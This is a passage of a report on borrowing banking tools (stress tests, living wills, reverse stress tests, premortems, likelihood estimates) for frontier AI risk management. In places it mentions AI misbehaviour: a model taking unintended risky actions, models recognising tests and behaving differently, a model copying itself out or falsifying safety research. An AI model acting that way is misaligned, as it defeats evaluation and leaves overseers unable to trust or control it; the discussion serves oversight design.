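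Zhang and colleagues propose that China require frontier developers to maintain safety policies with capability thresholds, like those of Western companies. The proposal mainly serves the first two phases. They compare it to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes that limit the losses. A living will serves the last two phases, so it would complement these policies.

The EU's code of practice also requires developers to define at least one level of dangerous capability that no model has reached and to estimate when their own models might reach it. These estimates could give authorities time to prepare a response.

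Laws and codes set deadlines for telling the authorities about an incident:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

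The model in OpenAI's September incident was offline again in less than three hours. Officials who hear about such an event a day later can investigate it and warn others, but stopping it in the first hours depends on the developer.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a page from Lieu's office, describes the bill, which would cover cases in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Officials could then step in if a company's leaders refused to act. But they would need to learn of the danger quickly and understand which systems to switch off, so they would have to rehearse with each developer beforehand.

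### Where the comparison with banks fails

A resolution authority can close a bank because the bank's accounts, licences and contracts exist within a legal system that recognises the authority's orders. A copied model can run without any of these. After the developer has closed, thieves can still run the model on their own computers and make more copies, and so can anyone who downloaded the weights if the developer published them. A developer's living will can therefore protect only the copies the developer still controls.

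A bail-in has no equivalent either. It works because a bank's failure is largely a financial loss, which creditors can absorb. Bondholders in an AI company could pay for new security or compensate victims, but converting their bonds into shares would not stop an epidemic.

Banking regulators can reject a living will, restrict the bank and take control of it if it fails. Banks in the euro area have also built up a resolution fund of about €80 billion. The AI industry has no such authority or fund. OpenAI chose when to pause in August and September, set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. If it had run out of money during either pause, no public body would have been responsible for guarding its models until somebody found a safe owner.

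## Keeping a stress test honest

OpenAI judged its own safety before it restarted training, and few people would trust a bank that did the same. Whether a stress test can produce an unfavourable result depends largely on who writes the scenario, who runs the models, what becomes public, and what an organisation must do if it falls short.

### The American test of 2009

By early 2009, investors no longer trusted what large American banks said about their losses. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls from his time at the Treasury that many banks could not credibly say how much they stood to lose on mortgages. Investors assumed the worst and sold bank shares, which made it harder for the banks to raise capital.

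The Treasury and the bank supervisors responded by testing the 19 most important banking groups against two scenarios. One followed the forecasts of the time, and the other assumed a deeper and longer recession:

| | Expected, 2009 | Expected, 2010 | Adverse, 2009 | Adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
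| House prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

Supervisors worked out a range of loss rates for each type of loan. They then repeatedly discussed each bank's loans with it and checked the data and assumptions behind its estimates. In May they published the scenarios, the basic method and every bank's result. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, $75 billion in total, and had six months to arrange it. Nine found private investors, while the tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more money from the Treasury.

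Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell to its level before the worst of the crisis. The test doesn't fully explain the recovery, because the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and the Federal Reserve was lending on a huge scale. The adverse scenario wasn't especially harsh, since unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than the scenario assumed for that year. Investors probably believed the results because supervisors had checked the banks' figures, named the weak banks and told each of them how much capital it needed.

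Supervisors could be frank because public money backed the banks. The Treasury had already put just under $190 billion into 18 of the 19 banks, and any bank that could not raise enough from investors could ask for more.

### Why supervisors avoid bad news

Without such support, a supervisor that names a weak bank may start a run on it. Judge argues in *Stress Testing During Times of War* (2020) that regulators in a crisis will therefore hesitate to produce bad news, let alone publish it, unless they have the tools to deal with it. A supervisor might, for example, choose a scenario too mild to reveal anything. Judge's summary of her argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (2020), suggests that a time-limited government backstop may be critical to making tests robust and getting the results published.

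She found meaningful weaknesses in the Federal Reserve's test of June 2020, its first during system-wide distress since 2009. The Federal Reserve had written the official scenario before the pandemic, so it added three that reflected the new conditions. It published each bank's result for the old scenario but only totals for the new ones, so investors could not learn which banks the pandemic threatened most.

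The early European tests went much worse:

| Test | Banks tested | Banks that fell short | Total shortfall | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion | Ireland's two largest banks passed, and in November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks |
| July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion | Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, passed with a capital ratio of 10.4%, and governments had to rescue it in October |

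Investors were most afraid that a government such as Greece's would not repay its debts. The 2010 test applied losses to the government bonds that banks held for trading, but not to the much larger amount they planned to keep until repayment. Banks ran their own models, and national supervisors checked the results, though they had reasons to protect their own country's banks. Dexia's immediate problem was that it could not renew its short-term borrowing, a risk that a capital test does not measure.

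Judge's argument fits these tests well. The European Union had no common fund that could put capital directly into a weak bank, and a scenario in which Greece defaulted would have suggested that officials expected a default. But this doesn't prove anyone chose a mild scenario for these reasons, since national loyalty or error could have had the same effect.

In 2014 the ECB tested 130 banks just before it became their supervisor. It first checked whether the banks had valued their existing loans correctly, and then ran the stress test. It found 25 banks short of capital by a total of €25 billion, about ten times the shortfall found in 2011. The ECB had not supervised these banks while their problems grew, and it had good reason to uncover old losses before anyone could blame it for them.

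### The American dispute over publishing the models

Since 2020, the Federal Reserve's stress test has set part of each bank's capital requirement, so banks have a strong interest in how the test calculates their losses. In December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would invite public comment on its models and scenarios. Trade associations representing the largest banks sued the Federal Reserve over the test's secrecy the same month. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve published the equations and coefficients behind the 21 models that produce the results.

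Fairness is part of the case for publication. A model that raises a bank's requirement by one percentage point can cost it billions of dollars, and a bank can hardly contest a calculation it can't see. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025) that capital requirements should not escape "meaningful public scrutiny". She also said that the board had promised more openness to try to avoid litigation. Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* gives the banks' view that the law requires public comment.

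The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) also argues that publishing the models will make them more accurate, because academics, analysts and banks will find mistakes its own staff have missed. Goldman Sachs had already won an appeal in 2024 over how the test projected its income, which lowered its capital buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%. Secrecy may also discourage useful lending, because a bank that can't predict how the test will treat a loan may decide not to make it.

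One of the ten objections Barr (2025) gave in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* is that banks will complain only about mistakes that hurt them. Suppose a model overstates five kinds of loss by $1 billion each and understates five others by the same amount, so that the total is correct. If banks persuade the Federal Reserve to fix only the overstatements, the model will understate total losses by $5 billion.

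Barr also expects the models to go out of date, because each important change will need a long public process. The published model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went out of date in the same way. If banks can see that the models underestimate losses on one kind of asset, they will all have a reason to buy more of it. The Federal Reserve accepts that this "model monoculture", gaming and slower updates are dangers, but judged that the benefits justified the risks.

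### How banks adjust to the test

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the official scenario. These hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. Barr says the hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts were short-term, and renewing them as a real recession developed would have been prohibitively expensive.

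The invented bank from the earlier sections starts with a capital ratio of 11%, which falls by 5.9 points in the test. Suppose it buys a three-month contract that pays $1.5 billion if share prices collapse. The test counts the payment, so the bank's required buffer falls by 1.5 points. The bank then pays out $1.5 billion of capital to shareholders. A recession develops slowly, and the contract expires before share prices collapse.

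| | Starting ratio | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Test without the contract | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Test with the contract | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| Real recession after the payout to shareholders | 9.5% | 3.6% |

The bank looks safer in the test but ends up below the 4.5% minimum in the recession.

Supervisors eventually stopped this practice while most details of the models were still secret. Gaming therefore doesn't require full publication, although publication makes it easier. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much easier. Barr complains that the Federal Reserve admits in its proposal that gaming will increase but doesn't try to measure the effect of gaming on capital.

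Banks can also change what they own for a few weeks around the test date. The Federal Reserve published its draft 2026 scenarios in October 2025 but tested most of the banks' assets as they stood on 31 December. Federal Reserve board member Cook (2026), in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, warned that this gave banks "a window to change their answers", for instance by reshuffling their securities. Cook supported freezing banks' capital buffers for that year partly because the freeze removed the reward for such changes.

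### What the Federal Reserve decided

The board adopted the changes in September 2026, with only Barr opposed. It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Averaging results over two years will reportedly begin in 2028, so that it uses only models on which the public has had a chance to comment. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

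Its proposal also dealt with Cook's objection. The test would use each bank's assets on 30 September, before the scenarios come out, and the market shock could apply to any date in the previous year. A bank can't rearrange assets it held on a date that has already passed. But the data would be three months older, and the earlier date wouldn't stop a bank from permanently moving into assets whose risks the published models underestimate.

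Barr estimated that the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised the banks' projected ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about 100 basis points, or $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve replied that a new model of banks' income would largely cancel this out. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model relies on the banks' own estimates. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' combined capital fell less in the 2026 test than in any since the 2020 reform. This is consistent with Barr's warning that the models had become more lenient, but the scenario and the banks' assets had also changed.

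Barr prefers to separate the test from capital requirements. Ordinary rules would set the buffers high enough to keep total capital from falling. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models private, change them quickly and run several scenarios. But requirements would reflect each bank's own risks less closely. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants supervisors to use the test to find weaknesses rather than to set capital, according to 鲍.

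The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of test. The more a result hurts a bank, the stronger the bank's claim to know how the supervisor reached it, and the more the bank gains by using that knowledge to game the test. A test meant only to discover weaknesses can stay unpredictable without being unfair to anyone. Supervisors need both kinds, and a regulator of frontier AI would too.

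### Who should write an AI developer's scenarios

A developer that writes its own scenarios can avoid bad news without lying. Its staff might describe an attack in detail but choose one that the company's monitoring already catches. The simplest remedy banks use, a separate scenario team, would work here. The executive responsible for the next launch should not oversee the team or decide its members' pay and promotion. The team still needs engineers who know the systems well, so the company could lend it a few for a fixed period.

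Board ownership also carries over, as long as the directors receive the team's report before the executives can edit it. But directors answer mainly to shareholders, so a board may take a threat to the company more seriously than a threat to the public. An outside body should add its own scenarios, as bank supervisors do. It could keep them secret until the exercise begins, so that the developer has no time to prepare for them specifically.

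Secrecy matters for the models as well as the staff, because the text of a public scenario may end up in a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well in a familiar test and differently elsewhere. An AI regulator therefore has to worry about gaming by the model as well as by the company, whereas a bank regulator doesn't have to worry that loans will recognise a stress test.

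### Who should mark the test

The Federal Reserve can check a bank's stress test results by running its own models on the bank's data. An AI regulator could not do the same yet, because nobody has a reliable model of how often a developer's safeguards fail, so it would have to inspect the safeguards directly. Using past dates, as the Federal Reserve does, would help. An inspector could choose a day from the previous year and ask for that day's records of who had access to the model, which exceptions were open and how long each alert went unanswered. The developer could not improve its practices just for the inspection, although the inspector would need some protection against altered records.

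Developers often hire outside evaluators, who may want to be hired again. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008, because the banks that created mortgage securities paid them for ratings and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the results. The banks also knew enough about the agencies' methods to design securities that would barely qualify for a high rating, and many of those securities later collapsed.

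A regulator could reduce this pressure by collecting a fee from every developer and choosing the evaluators itself. A fixed term of, say, three years that the developer can't end early would protect an evaluator who reports something unwelcome. The regulator should also use more than one evaluator. If a single firm tested every developer with the same methods, they might all learn to pass its tests and share whatever weaknesses those tests missed.

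### What to publish, and what a bad result should lead to

Publishing every bank's result helped in 2009 because investors could respond by supplying capital, but publishing an unrepaired weakness in a developer's security would mainly help attackers. The developer could instead give the details to a regulator immediately and publish only the number of serious weaknesses, how many it repaired on time and who checked the repairs. It could release more once the information would no longer help attackers. Outsiders would have to rely on the regulator in the meantime, so the regulator's independence would matter more than it does in banking.

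Fixing the consequence of a failed test in advance would also work well for AI developers. In 2009, each bank that fell short had an amount to raise, a deadline, and a backup source of capital if it couldn't raise that amount. A developer's shortfall might be measured in time. If staff need 90 minutes to cut a connection and thieves need only 60 to copy the model, the shortfall is 30 minutes. The rule could give the developer 60 days to close the gap, and require it to disconnect the model from outside networks until then. Agreeing on this before the test matters because, once the result is known, somebody will argue that the launch is too important to delay.

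The public money is the hardest thing to copy, because no payment can instantly fix a weak safeguard or recall a stolen model. But a regulator will still be reluctant to find a fault if its only response is to shut down a service that hospitals depend on. A fallback would make it easier for the regulator to act. This could be an older model for essential customers, or a shared group of security engineers whom the regulator can send to a developer that lacks its own.

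A fixed penalty also gives developers a reason to look less hard for weaknesses. A company that must take its model offline whenever its own staff find a serious weakness may stop asking them to search. The regulator could apply the fixed penalty only to a small number of standard tests. A developer that reported a weakness from its own exploratory exercises would still have to repair it by an agreed date but would pay no fine, while hiding a weakness would carry a heavy penalty.

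## Do scenario methods handle rare catastrophes better than likelihood scores?

Scenario methods (stress tests and reverse stress tests) are better than likelihood scores for finding new dangers, working out how safeguards could fail together, and preparing a response. Likelihood scores are more useful for ranking risks and deciding how much to spend on each. Neither is enough on its own to decide whether a developer should build a model at all.

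| Task | Scenario methods | Likelihood scores |
|---|---|---|
| Find dangers nobody has listed | Good, if people start from several different failures | Poor, because staff score only the risks already on the list |
| See how safeguards could fail together | Good | Poor on a grid, better in a fault tree with sound figures |
| Prepare a response | Good | Little help |
| Rank risks | Poor, because a vivid story seems likelier than it is | Good when the estimates differ by more than their likely errors |
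| Decide how much to spend | Useful for finding what to spend it on | Necessary, though a rough range may be enough |
| Decide whether to proceed | Can reveal a reason to stop, but can't establish safety | Necessary for weighing the total risk, which nobody can yet estimate well |

The evidence is strongest for the first task. It comes from psychology experiments and engineering projects rather than from AI companies.

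### Finding dangers nobody had listed

Psychologists have tested the premortem, a simple method similar to the reverse stress test. Before a project begins, team members imagine that it has failed, and each writes down possible reasons.

In 1989 Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that the experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein, who popularised the technique, later wrote that it improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%, which the experiment did not show.

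A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring quality. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project in which serious problems had surprised the planners. Expert reviewers scored the answers and checked whether any team had found those problems.

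The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the dangers that the real planners had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the thesis on this research, reports that the premortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests. This experiment is the most relevant because the participants were experienced and the experimenters knew what had gone wrong. But engineers already understand many of the ways a fuse can fail, which is less true of a new AI model.

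Experience with premortems outside the laboratory is also favourable. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site. It concluded that the premortems had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks.

However, imagining failure may lead people to blame the wrong things. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) report three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. People who imagined failing became less confident, but they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The difference was clearest when they were compared with people who had imagined succeeding. At an AI developer, this bias could lead people to list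 many scenarios involving brilliant attackers and few in which the company's own staff grant unsafe exceptions.

### How one scenario can narrow attention

A scenario can also make people overlook events that differ from it. In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had assessed each national risk using a single "reasonable worst case" scenario, and influenza dominated their pandemic planning.

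The UK government's 2017 National Risk Register estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and that an outbreak of another new infectious disease could kill up to 100. Covid-19 belonged to the second category and killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

The flu plan treated the spread of the virus as inevitable, so officials concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. They gave much less thought to mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. The Inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases.

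Likelihood scoring was also partly to blame, because officials also rated each worst case for likelihood and impact, and their low estimate for new diseases gave them a reason not to prepare for one. A reverse stress test might have helped if it had started from an outcome, such as 200,000 deaths from an infection, without naming the virus. Officials could then have asked which kinds of infection would cause that many deaths and which of them the flu plan would not stop.

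An AI developer could make a similar mistake if its only loss-of-control scenario were a model copying itself to an outside computer. The developer might detect copying reliably but have no way to notice a model that falsified the results of safety research without copying itself.

### Joint failures

In the hypothetical theft described earlier, the analysts found the shared condition because they had to explain why all three safeguards failed at once. Staff who rate "approval bypassed", "transfer limit lifted" and "alert missed" as separate risks don't have that reason to look for a connection.

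The weakness comes from scoring the risks separately, not from using numbers. Once the analysts find the shared condition, engineers can add it to a fault tree and estimate how much it matters. But none of the premortem experiments measured whether people find shared causes, so the case for scenarios here depends on reasoning and past accidents.

### Preparing a response

An engineer on duty can't work out whom to call or what to switch off from a yearly probability of 1%. Working through a scenario helps with both, as UK insurers found when the PRA simulated three weeks of disasters. But experiments suggest that finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

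In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Students who did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

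Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, repeated the main comparison with a different plan, in which a university tells everyone to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Among 53 students, the premortem again reduced confidence, while imagining success did not. In a second experiment with 43 students, working alone or in groups made no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

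Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and neither experiment measured how good the plan was. The recovery in confidence that Veinott and colleagues found is also a concern, because a team that has just listed remedies may feel safe before anyone has carried them out.

In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through the early part of a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail and 16.7 remedies. They often worried that the game was too complicated, but few simplified it. Gandhi and colleagues likewise found that people who had imagined failure did no more to improve their results than people who had not. An AI developer could list dozens of ways to lose control of a model without changing its launch date, so a reverse stress test needs dates and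 budgets for the remedies, and someone outside the team to check them.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

A detailed scenario can seem more probable than a simple one, although adding details can't make it more probable. A flood caused by an earthquake, for example, can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. Psychologists call the mistake of thinking it is more likely the conjunction fallacy.

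Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1982 with 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some judged the chance that an event would happen in 1983, and others judged the chance that both the event and a possible cause would happen. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means).

| Event | Judges | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
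| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (an earthquake in California) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (a Russian invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (a dramatic rise in oil prices) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Students judged a flood caused by a California earthquake more likely than a flood anywhere in North America, which would include any such flood. Forecasters gave a diplomatic crisis more than three times the probability when the scenario began with an invasion.

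Different forecasters judged each version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who judged only the suspension may not have thought of an invasion, in which case the scenario corrected an underestimate. The experiment can't establish which group was closer to the truth. But people also make the error of rating the more detailed version as more likely when they see both together. When 115 students compared two versions of another question, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had one.

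The best-known example concerns Linda, a fictional woman whose description makes her seem like a feminist. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In 2021, Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated a later version of this experiment with 1,032 people, after publishing their plan. They found the effect again for Linda but apparently not for a second character, James, so the fallacy seems to depend on the story.

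Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, asking students to explain the outcome as well made no difference.

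Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) found that people who imagined a disease felt more or less likely to catch it depending on how easily they could picture it. A team that spends a month on an engineered virus scenario may therefore overrate that danger, while a team that struggles to picture a loss of control may wrongly conclude that it is nearly impossible.

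Scenarios can also make a system seem too safe. Tversky and Kahneman note that they favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over those that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose an AI developer's safeguards could fail in 50 independent ways, each with a yearly chance of 0.2%. A developer that considered these failures one at a time would find none worth worrying about, but the chance that at least one happens in a year is about 9.5%.

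### The case for keeping probabilities

A developer has a limited budget, and without probabilities it is likely to fund the team with the most vivid story. Suppose two teams each ask for $10 million to reduce the risk of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people. The first team's account is gripping and the second's is dull. If the second disaster is 20 times as likely and the money would halve either risk, funding the first team would save, on average, a twentieth as many lives as funding the second.

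A decision about whether to guard against a disaster implies a probability, even if nobody writes it down. A developer that declines to spend $10 million a year to halve the chance of a $20 billion disaster is acting as if the yearly chance were below 0.1%, at least if money is all that matters. Writing the figure down lets colleagues challenge it.

British regulators did not think scenarios could replace likelihood either. Even their rule on reverse stress tests requires firms to judge whether the risk of failure is unacceptably high.

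### Does a guessed probability add anything?

The usual reply is that a guess adds no information. The earlier example, in which colleagues scored the same catastrophe 3, 6 and 9, supports this because each score only repeated a guess. Grouping likelihoods into bands also discards some of what people do know. The grid's "rare" row includes yearly chances of both 0.9% and 0.0001%, although the first is 9,000 times the second.

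But a rough estimate can still settle some decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve the chance of a $20 billion disaster. It pays for itself if the yearly chance without it is above 0.5%:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × damage) = $50 million ÷ (0.5 × $20 billion) = 0.5%

| Range of the experts' estimates | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.1% | Don't buy it, whichever expert is right |
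| 0.1% to 5% | The estimates don't settle the question |
| 1% to 10% | Buy it, whichever expert is right |

In the first and last rows, the experts' guesses differ by a factor of 10 or more but are still good enough for deciding whether to buy the safeguard. For catastrophes without precedent, cases like the middle row are probably more common. A developer that also counts deaths would have a lower break-even point, so it might still buy the safeguard.

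A guess becomes more useful when people break it into parts. Suppose one colleague puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% and another at 2%. They write down how they reached those figures:

| | First colleague | Second colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt defeats the safeguards | 1% | 4% |
| Chance that the attackers then cause a catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
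| Approximate yearly chance | 0.5% | 2% |

The two colleagues disagree only about the safeguards, which engineers can test. If a test team defeated the safeguards in 8 of 200 realistic attempts, the second colleague's figure would look much more plausible. The estimates in the other two rows would still be guesses, and both colleagues could be wrong about them in the same way.

A guessed likelihood therefore adds little, if anything, when it is only a band on a grid, but it is useful when it comes with stated reasons that someone can check. The developer can also track how accurate its estimators are. Of 100 events that they rate 10% likely, such as a test team getting past the monitoring system in a given month, about ten should happen. A bad record is a strong reason to doubt their estimates of rare catastrophes, though a good record on frequent events doesn't prove that they can judge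 rare ones.

### Proposals to put a number on AI risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers start by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk that they commit not to exceed. Developers would eventually express this tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. Because severity is hard to quantify, they could for now describe a scenario and limit its probability. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

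They offer that figure only to illustrate the form. It would be very loose as an actual limit, because a 10% chance each year means a 65% chance over ten years. By contrast, US aviation rules allow fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

The developer then turns its tolerance into pairs of measurements. A risk indicator, such as a score on hacking tasks, determines how well the safeguards must perform. Suppose the developer tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a successful attack, and experts think the chance would be 10% for a model with a certain score and no safeguards. The safeguards must then stop 90% of attacks. If they can't, development has to stop until they can.

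This gives the developer a clear rule, but it depends on the 10% estimate. If the true chance without safeguards were 40%, safeguards that stopped 90% of attacks would leave a risk of 4%, four times the tolerance. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, who would base their estimates on tests of the model. They also think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation, because the public bears the risk.

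A harsher criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five included a process for estimating the total risk or stated how much risk would be acceptable. Collman and colleagues argue that the companies therefore treat any danger they have not identified as small enough to ignore.

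Collman and colleagues cite Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive models as one example. The company said it did not yet understand this ability well enough to include it in its commitments. But it also promised in its policy to make a compelling case that it had not left out any source of substantial risk. They reply that poor understanding of a danger is no evidence that the danger is small. They want developers to publish estimates for all dangers, including those nobody has thought of, "even if that number is itself a guess".

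A list of scenarios can't establish that a model is safe. A developer that has blocked 20 routes to catastrophe still doesn't know how many others exist, and neither a risk matrix nor a reverse stress test would give it that number. The five policies date from December 2023 to March 2025, and some have since changed, but Stelling and colleagues found the same lack of probabilities in their later review.

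It is less clear that publishing numbers would make developers more honest. Collman and colleagues themselves say that competition gives companies strong reasons to play down the danger, so a company could publish a number that is too low. Even an honest estimate can be badly wrong, as was the estimate that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. A published estimate is useful mainly if the developer includes its reasoning and a range, and if outsiders can make the developer respond to their objections.

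Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with current knowledge, so they also expect an honest estimate to show that further development is unacceptably dangerous. A developer that disagrees would put a different number into the same calculation. The calculation can't settle their dispute, but it would show which assumptions they disagree about.

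### Choices that hold up across many futures

Robust decision making is a way to choose between options when people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts look for an option that does reasonably well in a wide range of plausible futures, instead of the best option for the future they think most likely. The work has four steps:

1. List the options.
2. Calculate how each would do in many different futures, often hundreds.
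3. Find the conditions in which each option does badly.
4. Improve the options, then decide which remaining weaknesses to accept.

Analysts can compare options by regret, the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. Suppose a developer can afford only one of three measures to protect a model from theft. The table gives invented figures for the damage, in billions of dollars, if each kind of theft is attempted.

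| Measure | Outside criminals | A dishonest employee | A breach at a supplier | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster monitoring | 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Fewer staff with access | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A second supplier | 6 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

If the thief is an outside criminal, reducing staff access leads to $5 billion of damage. The best measure would have limited the damage to $1 billion, so the regret is $4 billion. This is the largest regret for reducing access in any column. Every other measure has a larger maximum regret, so reducing access is the most robust choice.

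The developer has not used probabilities, but they could still improve its decision. If the two other kinds of theft are equally likely, faster monitoring has the lowest expected damage once the chance that the thief is an outside criminal exceeds about 47%. The developer needs only good reason to believe that this chance is above or below roughly half, not an exact figure.

The method also requires judgements of plausibility, because somebody has to choose the futures. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth future in which reducing access causes $10 billion of damage, perhaps because the few people who still have access can't respond in time, while the other two measures limit it to $2 billion. The largest regret from reducing access rises to $8 billion, and a second supplier becomes the most robust choice. If the new future is absurd, the developer has chosen the wrong measure because of it.

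Mengesha (2026) applies this way of thinking to AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mengesha argues that plans based on a single forecast tend to fail, either because people who disagree about the forecast never agree on a plan, or because they agree and are then unprepared when the forecast is wrong. Developers' policies have clear conditions for strengthening their own safeguards, but they deal poorly with crises that involve several organisations or cross from one kind of danger to another. In one such crisis, a model copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

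Mengesha proposes a public register of planned responses to such scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organisations could take part without agreeing on how likely any scenario was. To discourage empty promises, they might also have to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

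The register would suit AI developers well, because a plan that looks sensible on its own can fail if everyone depends on the same help. But it is still a tentative proposal, and it would help organisations coordinate more than it would help one developer choose between safeguards. The full version of robust decision making also needs a model that predicts how each option would perform in each future, and for AI catastrophes the figures in that model would largely be guesses.

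### Combining the two methods

The experiments support using scenarios to find dangers and plan responses, then using probabilities to decide between them. The order matters because imagining a disaster can change how likely it seems. A developer could ask one group to estimate the chance of a broad outcome, such as any theft of its best model, before reading any scenarios. A second group would write scenarios by working back from the theft. The first group would then read them and explain any change to its estimate. It would have good reason to raise the estimate if the scenarios revealed a new common cause, but not if they only described the thieves in more detail.

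In a 2021 study described in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, people judged pandemic risks better when they combined facts about the risks with imagined consequences. But those people had real data about the virus, and an AI developer would not have such data about its worst catastrophes.

The developer should give estimates for those as ranges and check whether any figure in the range would change its decision. If one would, the developer can choose the measures that hold up best across the scenarios while it looks for better evidence. It should stop even without an estimate if it finds, for example, a plausible route to an irreversible catastrophe that no working safeguard blocks.

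None of the experiments described here compared a reverse stress test with a risk matrix. Gallop and Bischoff compared premortems with brainstorming, and Veinott and colleagues compared them with methods such as listing pros and cons. The premortems were also much simpler than a bank's reverse stress test, which can involve months of work and detailed models.

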